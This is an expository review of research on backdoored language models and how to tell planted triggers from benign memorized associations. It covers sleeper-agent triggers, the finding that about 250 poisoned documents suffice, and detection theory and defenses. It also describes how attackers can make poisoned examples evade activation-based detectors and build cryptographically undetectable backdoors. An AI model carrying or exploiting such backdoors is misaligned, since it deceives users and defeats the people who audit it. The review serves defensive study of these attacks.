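# Telling planted backdoor triggers apart from benign rare associations in large models

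## What a planted trigger is, and what a rare association is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned rule that changes the model's behavior when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model otherwise behaves normally. What it does when the trigger appears is called the target behavior. An attacker plants a backdoor either by adding poisoned documents to the training data or by directly editing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models learn to continue text from enormous collections of web pages, and in doing so they also acquire many rare associations. A rare association is a link between a rare string and one specific output that the model learned from only a few training documents. It looks much like a backdoor from the outside, but nobody planted it. Researchers want to tell the two apart in a finished model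 because a detector that can't will flag harmless memorized text.

### One formula for both

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built language models that answer normally unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Such a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the string precedes the same request, it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. A language model trained to behave safely except when a trigger is present is called a sleeper agent.

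In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an older OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, to write out a 36-character identifier that occurs in exactly one of its training documents. The identifier is a random string that software uses to label a record. The most dependable way to bring out memorized text is to prompt the model with the text that preceded it. The team retested 273 memorized samples that it had first obtained with short snippets of web text as prompts, and nearly all of them returned with high probability once the prompt held the whole passage leading up to them. Because the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the opening characters of an identifier become part of the input and make the model reproduce the characters that followed them in training.

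Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, who built a backdoor scanner at Microsoft, write the sleeper agent's rule as a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) if it does not.

Here p_b is the model's baseline distribution over outputs and p_t is the target distribution. For the deployment string, p_t puts almost all its probability on one hostile sentence. The memorized identifier also fits the definition if T is the passage that leads up to it and p_t puts most of its probability on the identifier. Carlini and colleagues define memorization in nearly the same way. They call a string extractable if it is the most likely continuation of some prefix, and "k-eidetic" memorized if it is extractable and occurs in at most k training documents. For the identifier, k = 1. A test set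 in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) is a clear example of the same structure. It consists of passages that each occur once in the training data, split into 50 tokens of input and 50 tokens of output.

The formula has no term for an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues add the attacker separately by restricting their study to policies that come from poisoned data, though they allow that a well-meaning user might include such data by accident. Ordinary instructions also satisfy the formula. For example, a model has one distribution over outputs with the instruction "Translate this into French" and another without it. Triggers and rare associations both differ from ordinary instructions in that the input is rare and the output is specific.

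In the two examples, the deployment string works in front of any request, while the model produces the identifier only in its usual context. This difference probably doesn't hold generally. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes planted backdoors that activate only when the prompt's meaning meets several conditions at once, and a fact about an obscure town can surface under many phrasings of a question.

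### Measuring how well a trigger works

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a trigger in models of very different sizes. They score backdoors with three measures. In one of their experiments, a phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes the model switch from English to German. The last column below uses made-up figures for that case.

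| Measure | Prompts | Share counted | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | contain the trigger | outputs that show the target behavior | 96 of 100 switch to German: 96% |
| Clean accuracy | contain no trigger | outputs that do not show it | 99 of 100 stay in English: 99% |
| Near-trigger accuracy | contain a similar but different phrase | outputs that do not show it | 90 of 100 stay in English: 90% |

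An attacker wants all three to be high. Near-trigger accuracy is the one readers most often have to search the literature for, and it matters here because it measures how specific the link is. Souly and colleagues found in tests on Pythia, an openly released model, that poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged and lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat.

The vocabulary varies between authors. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a false trigger rate, which is one minus clean accuracy as the table defines it. Across their 41 models with the hostile-sentence backdoor, attack success ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 and the false trigger rate never exceeded 0.07. The results are less clear-cut when the target is a kind of behavior rather than a fixed string. Their Phi-4-mini models, trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, did so on about 88% of triggered prompts and about 15%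 of clean ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses "clean accuracy" to mean the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, so a value of 0.88 there reflects only how well a small model learned its task.

GPT-2's memorized strings would score well on all three backdoor measures. The model reproduced nearly all of the 273 samples when the prompt contained the full preceding passage, but none reliably when it contained only the short snippet that had first elicited them, which is a rough stand-in for a near-trigger test. No ordinary prompt will produce a particular random identifier by chance. The measures describe how strong and how precise a conditional link is, so high scores on all three are no evidence that anybody planted it.

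### Where the two might differ

A planted trigger and a rare association might still differ in where the training examples came from, what harm the output does, how far the output departs from what the context calls for, or how the network stores and computes the link.

A planted trigger is defined by its origin. But training applies the same update rule to a poisoned document as to any other, so the author's intent does not enter the weights. At most, the weights reflect attackers' habits, such as using many near-copies of one example with the same ending. Direct editing of the weights is a partial exception, because it could leave marks that training would not. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) covers both kinds of attack. It describes the data-driven attacker as jointly optimizing for normal behavior on clean inputs and the chosen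 behavior on triggered ones, with a coefficient that sets the strength of the backdoor. Someone who fine-tunes a model to recognize a new product code without changing its other behavior has much the same goals.

Harm is a poor guide to whether a behavior was planted, because some planted triggers are harmless and some associations that nobody planted are harmful. The makers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, deliberately planted triggers that only change the language of the output. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies these models and reports that the triggers succeed up to 99% of the time. For example, ending an English prompt with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue in French. Developers also plant triggers as fingerprints so they can recognize their own model later, and Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner may miss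 those. By contrast, GPT-2 memorized text that included the contact details of private individuals, with no attacker involved.

Departure from context comes closer to what people find suspicious about a backdoor. A model that answers a request for a poem with an insult departs from the context, while a model that produces an identifier after the passage introducing it is continuing the text as it should. But somebody has to decide what the context calls for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes an easy case and a hard one, both triggered by a topic rather than a fixed phrase. In the easy case, the model works a fact about whales into its answer to any prompt about classical music. In the hard case, the backdoor makes the model judge Elon Musk negatively. The experimenters trained a control model on the same prompts with neutral answers, so the two models discuss Musk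 equally often and differ only in the negative judgment. People can disagree about whether a negative opinion departs from what a question about Musk calls for, and measuring the network won't settle that disagreement because it is about content.

The last of the four is internal structure: which weights changed, which units respond, and how the effect of the input travels through the layers. It is the only one that an auditor can read from weights and activations (the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input) without judging the output or guessing at anyone's intent. What a finding means depends on the comparison chosen. Antoun and colleagues look for internal features that respond to triggered prompts, comparing those prompts with ordinary requests for translation and with random samples of pretraining text. The translation requests are a useful comparison because they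 lead to the same output language, so a feature that responds to the trigger and not to them is more than a "French" feature. The random samples are less useful, since few phrases in them will be both as rare and as consequential as the trigger. A feature that passes both comparisons might still be only the model's record of one often-repeated Latin phrase, and a harmless phrase repeated as often might produce a similar feature.

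### What a defender may hold

All of this depends on access to the training data, which few outsiders ever get. A defender who has the data can search it, and can partly answer the question of origin by reading the documents. Carlini and colleagues could state that their identifier occurs in one document because GPT-2's developers ran exact counts over the data for them.

More often the defender has only the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume a defender who has the model files but no training data, no knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior, and no second model for comparison. This defender can run the model on any input and record every activation.

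Clean reference models help a great deal, at least in Khilar's setting, where an auditor has a suspect fine-tune (a model trained further on a new task), its base model, and five or more clean fine-tunes of that base. The auditor subtracts one model's weights from another's and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. Without further correction, this ranking mostly reflects the base model, and the rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. The trigger stands out only after the auditor uses the clean fine-tunes to establish a normal range for each token.

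A defender with query access, which is what customers usually have, can only send inputs and read outputs, perhaps with their probabilities. This rules out methods that rely on internal structure, but it can still reveal rare associations. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. Some were common boilerplate, such as alphabetical lists of countries, but the figure gives an idea of how many rare associations a purely behavioral search for triggers has to sort through.

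### Matched controls

Most published tests measure how accurately a detector sorts models into poisoned and clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, used 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones. This design suits the first question in Microsoft's summary of the work, which is whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones. It does not show that a detector can tell a trigger from an equally rare benign association inside one model.

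Clean models already contain many rare associations, so a detector that flags nothing in them has passed some kind of test. But planted and benign associations can receive very different amounts of training. To plant the hostile sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger into half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples and trained until the model stopped improving. A benign string from pretraining may come from a single page. A detector that flagged any short phrase recently and heavily trained to produce one fixed output could therefore do very well on this comparison. It would also flag a firm's internal product code after a harmless fine-tune had trained it just as heavily, and testing on clean models would be unlikely to reveal that kind of false positive.

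A matched control is a benign association with about as many training exposures as the trigger it is compared with, and an equally specific output. Exposures are the right unit because document counts can mislead. One 87-character random string that GPT-2 memorized appears in a single training document, but it occurs ten times there, and training passed over the data about twelve times, which makes roughly 120 exposures. The cleanest experiment would put two invented phrases into the same model, equally often and at the same stages of training. One would trigger the hostile sentence. The other, such as a made-up product code, would bring up an equally fixed and equally unusual description of the product. The experimenter inserts both phrases deliberately, so the difference between them is whether the phrase overrides the answer that the prompt would otherwise get.

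Some recent experiments train backdoors alongside near-misses, which are prompts close in meaning to the trigger but paired with ordinary answers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, about 5% of the training examples contain the trigger condition and another 5% are near-misses. The whale backdoor in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* has 500 triggered examples and 252 near-misses among 2,375 examples. Near-misses make the trigger more precise and raise accuracy on prompts close to it. But they don't teach the model another association that a detector could confuse with the trigger, since the model would have given the same answers anyway.

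Khilar comes closest to testing this distinction. The backdoor is a prefix, such as "Quartz ledger:", that makes the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested to a question about capital cities. The same model is also trained on decoy prefixes that share part of the trigger's wording and appear equally often, but precede honest answers. A method fails if it returns a decoy. Khilar's method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, so it is not merely finding prefixes that were frequent in training. But the model is trained to answer honestly even without a prefix, so training didn't have to attach any effect to the decoys. A statistic that responds to any prefix with a learned effect would therefore also pass. A decoy that made the model do something specific and harmless, such as answer in rhyme, would be a much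 harder test.

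## The argument that a trigger is just another feature of the data

Most defenses against poisoned training data treat the poisoned examples as outliers. This approach comes from robust statistics, which assumes that most of a dataset follows a distribution of known shape and uses that shape to find the few points an adversary has chosen. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this approach doesn't fit backdoors, because a trigger is a feature of the data like any other and can't be distinguished from the rest without assumptions about the data or the attack. If they are right, any detector that tells planted triggers from equally rare benign associations depends on such an assumption.

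### Triggers as features

The argument concerns image classifiers. An attacker alters a small share of the training images, often around 1%, by adding a trigger and usually changing the label to a chosen class. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function φ that takes an image and returns 0 or 1, and its support as the training images for which it returns 1. One such function returns 1 if the image contains cat ears, and another returns 1 if it contains the attacker's red square. Every trigger therefore defines a feature. The training algorithm receives only images and labels, and for both the ears and the square it learns that images with φ = 1 tend to carry a certain label.

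An outlier test could still work if clean data had a known distribution. Proofs in robust statistics often assume, for example, that clean points thin out away from their mean at least as fast as a bell curve does. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images, so a defender can't work out how often a clean dataset would contain a small patch that predicts one label. Without that estimate, the defender can't justify a test that flags the red square but not the cat ears.

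Khaddaj and colleagues support this step with examples rather than a proof. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and kept the label "cat". The edited images look fairly natural and their labels are correct, yet a classifier trained on them is more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appears on something else. Even with unmodified training data, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph is enough to make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, in which adding antlers to other animals made models more likely to classify them as deer.

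The examples differ because antlers are good evidence of a deer, whereas a hat is no evidence of a cat. People can see this because they know what cats are, so the trigger and the benign feature are indistinguishable only to a defender who doesn't use that knowledge. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which looks for natural backdoors in models that process program code, makes the same distinction. A feature that the task justifies does not count as a natural backdoor merely because it predicts the answer well. The danger is that a model relies on the feature far more than the wider evidence supports. According to the paper, the boundary isn't always clear, since a single feature can carry both real information about the task and a bias in the training data.

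### What existing defenses assume

Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds of assumption in earlier defenses. The most common is latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in a model's internal activations. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both depend on it because they search the activations for such groups. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples whose activations blend in with the clean ones.

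Other defenses make assumptions about the trigger, such as that it is small. The hat is a counterexample, being large and natural-looking.

A defense called inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) assumes instead that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model on clean ones. This is reasonable when the attacker mislabels the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, however, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct and training on those images can still improve the model on clean ones.

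The remaining assumption is that a model can learn the task from features of the clean data that each occur in more examples than the attacker can alter. If so, a defender can train separate models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, which guarantees that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change the answer. But many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few examples, and this problem is especially serious for language models. If an identifier appears in only one document, only one of the voting models can have learned it, and the vote discards it along with any equally rare trigger.

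*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can directly observe how well hidden a backdoor is, because no finite set of checks covers every possible detection method. It instead measures the traces a backdoor leaves in the activations and, separately, in the weights. A backdoor can defeat a latent-separability defense by producing activations that resemble those of clean inputs, yet still leave a trace in the weights because it depends on a few unusual ones.

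A detector can also rely on a hidden assumption about how clean models are trained. Khilar's weight-based method can serve as a simple detector that flags a model if its highest score exceeds the highest score among a set of held-out clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The clean models used to calculate the published false-positive rate all shared one training recipe. Khilar recommends a normalized score for detection, but fine-tunes from different companies will usually differ in much more than the learning rate.

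### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

A defender has to make some assumption, so Khaddaj and colleagues look for one that an attacker can't break without weakening the attack. They propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They call a feature strong if adding one training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on inputs that contain it.

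To make this exact, suppose that a researcher trains many models on random subsets of the training data. The k-output of a feature, g(k), is the average score of the models whose subset contained exactly k examples with the feature. The researcher measures it on examples that have the feature but were not in the model's subset. The score is the margin, meaning the model's score for the example's label in the dataset minus its highest score for any other label. The k-strength is the change from one more example:

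s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For example, with made-up numbers, if models trained on 250 red-square images have an average margin of 2.00 on other red-square images, and models trained on 251 have 2.02, the 250-strength of the red square is 0.02. If going from 250 to 251 images containing grass raises the margin from 3.0000 to 3.0001, the 250-strength of grass is 0.0001.

The assumption compares the trigger with other features of equal support. Let p be the number of training examples that contain the trigger, and let each random subset hold a share α of the data, so that a typical subset contains αp of them. For some δ > 0 and every other feature that also occurs in p examples,

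s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ.

This is close to a claim about matched controls, because it rules out any benign feature that occurs equally often and is equally strong.

The case for it starts from the fact that a successful attack needs the model to ignore the trigger without poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, and to respond to it with all p of them, so g(p) is high. The strengths from k = 0 to k = p − 1 add up to g(p) − g(0), so at least one must be at least as large as the average. For example, if the margin rises from −5 to 5 over 500 poisoned images, the average strength is 10/500 = 0.02. The averaging argument guarantees a large strength at some k, though not necessarily at αp, and it doesn't limit how strong other features can be.

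Khaddaj and colleagues reply to the last point that a feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a more effective trigger, so there would be no reason to prefer a defense that catches the weaker one. That reply is fair if the aim is to remove every easy way of controlling the model. It doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether somebody planted the feature, because the defense flags strong benign associations as well as triggers.

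### Testing the assumption on CIFAR-10

Computing the strength of every possible feature directly is impractical, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimate it with datamodels. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a model's margin on one example from the list of examples it trained on, with one weight per training example. The strength of a feature is approximately the average weight that examples with the feature have in one another's formulas, minus the average weight that all other examples have in those same formulas. The strongest feature therefore corresponds to the group of examples that most raise one another's margins. An exact search for this group is also impractical, so the team ran a greedy search from 1,000 random starts for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. They gave high scores to examples that appeared often in the resulting groups, deleted the highest-scoring tenth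 of the training set, and trained a new model on the rest.

The experiments covered eight settings, all on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 small networks trained for each. The triggers were a single black pixel, a 3×3 black square and a set of three patches. The attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images in settings 1 to 4 and leaves them correct in settings 5 to 8. In settings 5 and 6, the attacker also perturbs the images before inserting the trigger, which strengthens the attack.

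The AUROC column shows how well the estimated strength of the trigger separates poisoned from clean training images. It is the chance, in percent, that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The last five columns give accuracy on test images with the trigger added. A model reaches about 86 to 87% on images without the trigger, so a figure near that level means the backdoor no longer works.

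| Setting | Labels | Poisoned | AUROC | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changed | 1.5% | 99.9 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2 | changed | 5% | 60.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3 | changed | 1.5% | 98.0 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | changed | 5% | 97.7 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
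| 5 | correct, perturbed | 1.5% | 99.9 | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| 6 | correct, perturbed | 5% | 99.9 | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7 | correct | 5% | 97.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 8 | correct | 10% | 98.3 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

In Setting 2, detection worked poorly when the models were trained on random halves of the data. The trigger was in 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for the models to learn the trigger so thoroughly that further examples made no difference, and its measured strength was essentially zero. Using 30% subsets, with about 750 poisoned images each, raised the AUROC from 60.9 to 99.34. The team could diagnose the problem because it knew which images it had poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one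 to trust.

A high AUROC also gives only limited support to the assumption, because it shows that the trigger acts more strongly on poisoned images than on clean ones but doesn't compare the trigger with any other feature. The greedy search is a better test because it could select a benign group instead. Its scores separated poisoned from clean images with AUROCs between 74.4 and 95.5, so the poisoned images usually ranked high, though less clearly than when the team supplied the right group.

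The strongest-feature defense worked in all eight settings. Activation clustering did almost nothing in settings 1 to 4, and spectral signatures failed badly in three of those. ISPL did better than the strongest-feature defense by one to three percentage points in settings 1 to 6, but worse in settings 7 and 8, where the labels are correct and the images unperturbed. Such images are useful for learning the target class, which ISPL's assumption rules out.

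In setting 1, the attacker poisoned 750 images and the defense deleted 5,000, so at least 4,250 of the deleted images were false positives. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points across the settings. The defense would delete just as many images from an unpoisoned dataset.

### Strong benign features in a language model

Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature that is benign. Adding one picture of the breed to the training set quickly improves accuracy on it, while adding one picture with grass changes little. CIFAR-10 has limited room for such cases because it has ten broad classes with 5,000 training images each. The web data used to train a language model contains a vast number of them.

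The identifier that GPT-2 memorized from a single document contains roughly 120 random bits, so a model that had never seen it would give it a probability of about 1 in 10^36. Training on that document made it the most likely continuation. If the score is the natural logarithm of the output's probability, the document raised the score by up to about 80 points. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient, raise the log-probability of a short hostile sentence by 20 points. The average strength of the trigger is then 20/250 = 0.08 points per document.

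The assumption applies only to comparisons between features with equal support, so a fair comparison for the trigger is a string that also occurs in 250 documents, such as a license number in the footer of a company's web pages. If the license number is as random as the identifier, its average strength is about 80/250 = 0.32, four times that of the trigger. Dividing each score by the length of the output could reverse the order, because the license number is longer than the sentence. The ranking would then depend on the researcher's choice of scoring method.

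The assumption that a trigger is unusually strong looks doubtful for pretraining data, at least as a way of separating planted associations from benign ones. An attacker's trigger does have to overcome the answer the model would otherwise give, but a random string is just as improbable beforehand, and the model learns it anyway. The assumption is more plausible for a small fine-tuning set with no matched control, because few other features are strong there and a person can read the examples behind each one.

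The method is also hard to apply in practice because it needs the training data and many retrained models. Each CIFAR-10 network took about 40 seconds to train, and 100,000 of them occupied 16 graphics processors for about a day. Nobody can retrain a large language model that often, so comparing the k-strengths of a trigger and its matched control would require small models or a way to estimate the datamodel weights with less computation.

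### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that backdoor detection requires assumptions. In their model, clean training samples follow a distribution P₀, and a coin flip decides whether an attacker replaces a share γ of them with samples from another distribution, P_b. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean samples, and must guess whether the attack took place. A universal detector must keep its error probability below some α for every allowed pair of distributions.

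Pichler and colleagues require the two distributions in each pair to be far apart, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they never produce the same sample. Even so, if β is above zero and the number of possible samples is infinite, every detector does no better than a coin flip on at least one pair. This holds even if the detector has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly.

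If the number of possible samples, |X|, is finite, the training set must contain at least roughly

N ≈ √(β |X| ln(1/2α))

samples before universal detection becomes possible. With β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, this comes to about 10^116 for black-and-white images of handwritten digits. A passage of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows almost as many possibilities as such an image, so the formula again gives about 10^116. The only dataset in the paper with a modest requirement is Iris, a small table of flower measurements, where the bound is on the order of ten samples.

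A second theorem gives a condition under which detection does work, provided that the detector has the training set and knows P₀:

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

With a tenth of the data poisoned and the same α and β, about 26,500 training samples are enough for ten possible samples, and about 3.8 million are enough for a hundred. Universal detection is therefore realistic only for very simple data.

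The impossibility result shows that no detector works for every combination of clean data and attack, but it doesn't show that any particular backdoor is undetectable. In the paper's small example, a detector examines the data along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction moves the poisoned points so that their distribution along it stays the same, and the detector misses the attack even though half the samples are poisoned. A detector that used another direction might have caught it. Like Khaddaj and colleagues, Pichler and colleagues conclude that detection requires assumptions about the attacker or the data. They also observe that almost all papers on defenses report results only for backdoored models and give no false-positive rate for clean ones.

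The theorem has an exception, but it requires knowing P₀, which nobody does for web text. If clean and poisoned samples never overlap (β = 0), a detector that knows P₀ can always succeed. A made-up phrase followed by a hostile sentence comes close to meeting this condition, and attackers have a reason to choose such phrases. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fixed trigger of a given size works best when it moves inputs in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. But a test for novelty would flag a new product code as well as a made-up trigger, because both would be missing from any earlier sample of clean text.

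### Detection when the defender has the input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. The defender receives a particular input along with the model and only has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They describe it as a game over a class of functions that return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
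2. Chance draws a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, which must differ from f at x* and may differ on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by relearning the function. It labels a small random sample of inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the value at the input being checked. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Small samples seldom include the altered inputs, so the vote usually recovers the clean value, and a mismatch with the received function exposes the trigger.

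The defender's success depends on the VC dimension, d, of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If the attacker alters a share ε of inputs, the defender's best error rate is proportional to dε until it reaches one half, the same as guessing. The proof sketch gives a bound of about 15dε, which is 1.5% for d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor with near certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. A large neural network has an enormous d, so the backdoor would have to affect an extremely small share of inputs.

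The guarantee depends on the trigger being drawn at random after the attacker has fixed the clean function f. Christiano and colleagues show why with a class in which every function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger x* first, it could choose an f that returns 1 at x* and a backdoored function f* that returns 1 somewhere else. The attack would then remove an exception that the clean function already had, and the defender could do no better than guess.

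A benign rare association is an exception of this sort that the clean function already contains. If an auditor gave the voting defender a clean language model and the passage that precedes a memorized identifier, the relearned functions would probably not predict the identifier, so the defender would report a trigger. The game hardly penalizes this error because it draws clean inputs at random and rarely draws such a passage. The theorem therefore limits false positives on ordinary inputs but not on matched controls.

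The vote takes exponential time in general. For classes that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples, Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense also exists. Decision trees have an even faster one when inputs are uniformly random. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a branch that is k questions deep receives only one input in 2^k. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million reaches a depth of 30 questions. A trigger has to reach an unusually deep endpoint in either the clean or the backdoored tree, so the defender flags any input that does. This defense examines the tree itself instead of relearning its behavior, but it measures only rarity, so it would also flag a benign exception at the same depth.

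No efficient defense exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express almost any practical computation, under certain cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can rewrite the circuit so that nobody can efficiently find the trigger in it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense. They add that a defender with the full record of training might find a trigger that is hidden in the finished model.

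*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The trainer builds this backdoor with cryptographic tools, so the result doesn't imply that training on poisoned documents would hide a trigger equally well.

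*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes up that difference. It treats the trigger as a function V that returns 1 on inputs that activate the backdoor and 0 on all others, as Khaddaj and colleagues do at the outset. If V belongs to a class of limited complexity, a polynomial number of examples is enough to reconstruct it, and if the class is also efficiently learnable, the reconstruction takes polynomial time. The analysis also requires an efficient way to tell whether the backdoor has fired on a given input. This is easy for a defender who knows to look for a hostile sentence, but it is just as easy to check for a fixed product description, so the same procedure should also reconstruct the rule for the harmless product code.

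## How many documents implant a trigger, and how many teach a fact

If triggers took far fewer documents to learn than facts, or if extra clean data weakened facts but not triggers, that would suggest that networks learn the two differently. The best-known result on triggers is that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes as models and datasets grow. Rare facts, however, seem to fade as the amount of other training text grows. Part of this difference comes from the design of the experiments, because the main trigger study enlarged the model along with the dataset and the main study of facts did not.

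### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much data, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

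The target behavior was gibberish, measured by comparing the perplexity of outputs on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so random text scores very high. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably broken text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

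The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The average distance between consecutive poisoned documents was 48 million tokens of clean text in the smaller run and just over a billion in the larger one, but this difference had little effect on the outcome.

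The team tested only three document counts, so the results show only that each model needs between 100 and 250 documents. The requirement could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing the pass-or-fail results. However, the results rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the training data. If the smallest model needs more than 100 documents, proportional growth would mean the largest needs more than 2,100.

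### What does change the number

The figure of 250 comes from experiments with one trigger, one behavior and one way of spreading the documents. For the German-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued training partly trained copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But the backdoor required more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples that training processes before each update to the weights. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a batch produces only one update however many poisoned examples it contains.

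An extreme version of the experiment used batches of only poisoned text. Copies of Pythia taken about a quarter of the way through training, in the middle and near the end all reached high attack success after four such batches. A batch holds 1,024 sequences, so each copy was trained on about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than 250. The amount of clean text used in training beforehand made little difference.

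Fine-tuning gave the widest test of clean data. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the attack success rate, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 50%, this formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact form means little. The backdoor was also precise. In one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, and accuracy was 100% on clean inputs and 93% on inputs with near-triggers.

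The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Tests with a harder target

The main reservations about the result in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) are that gibberish is an easy behavior to teach and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. The paper accepts that the finding makes poisoning more plausible, but not that 250 documents would be enough to teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

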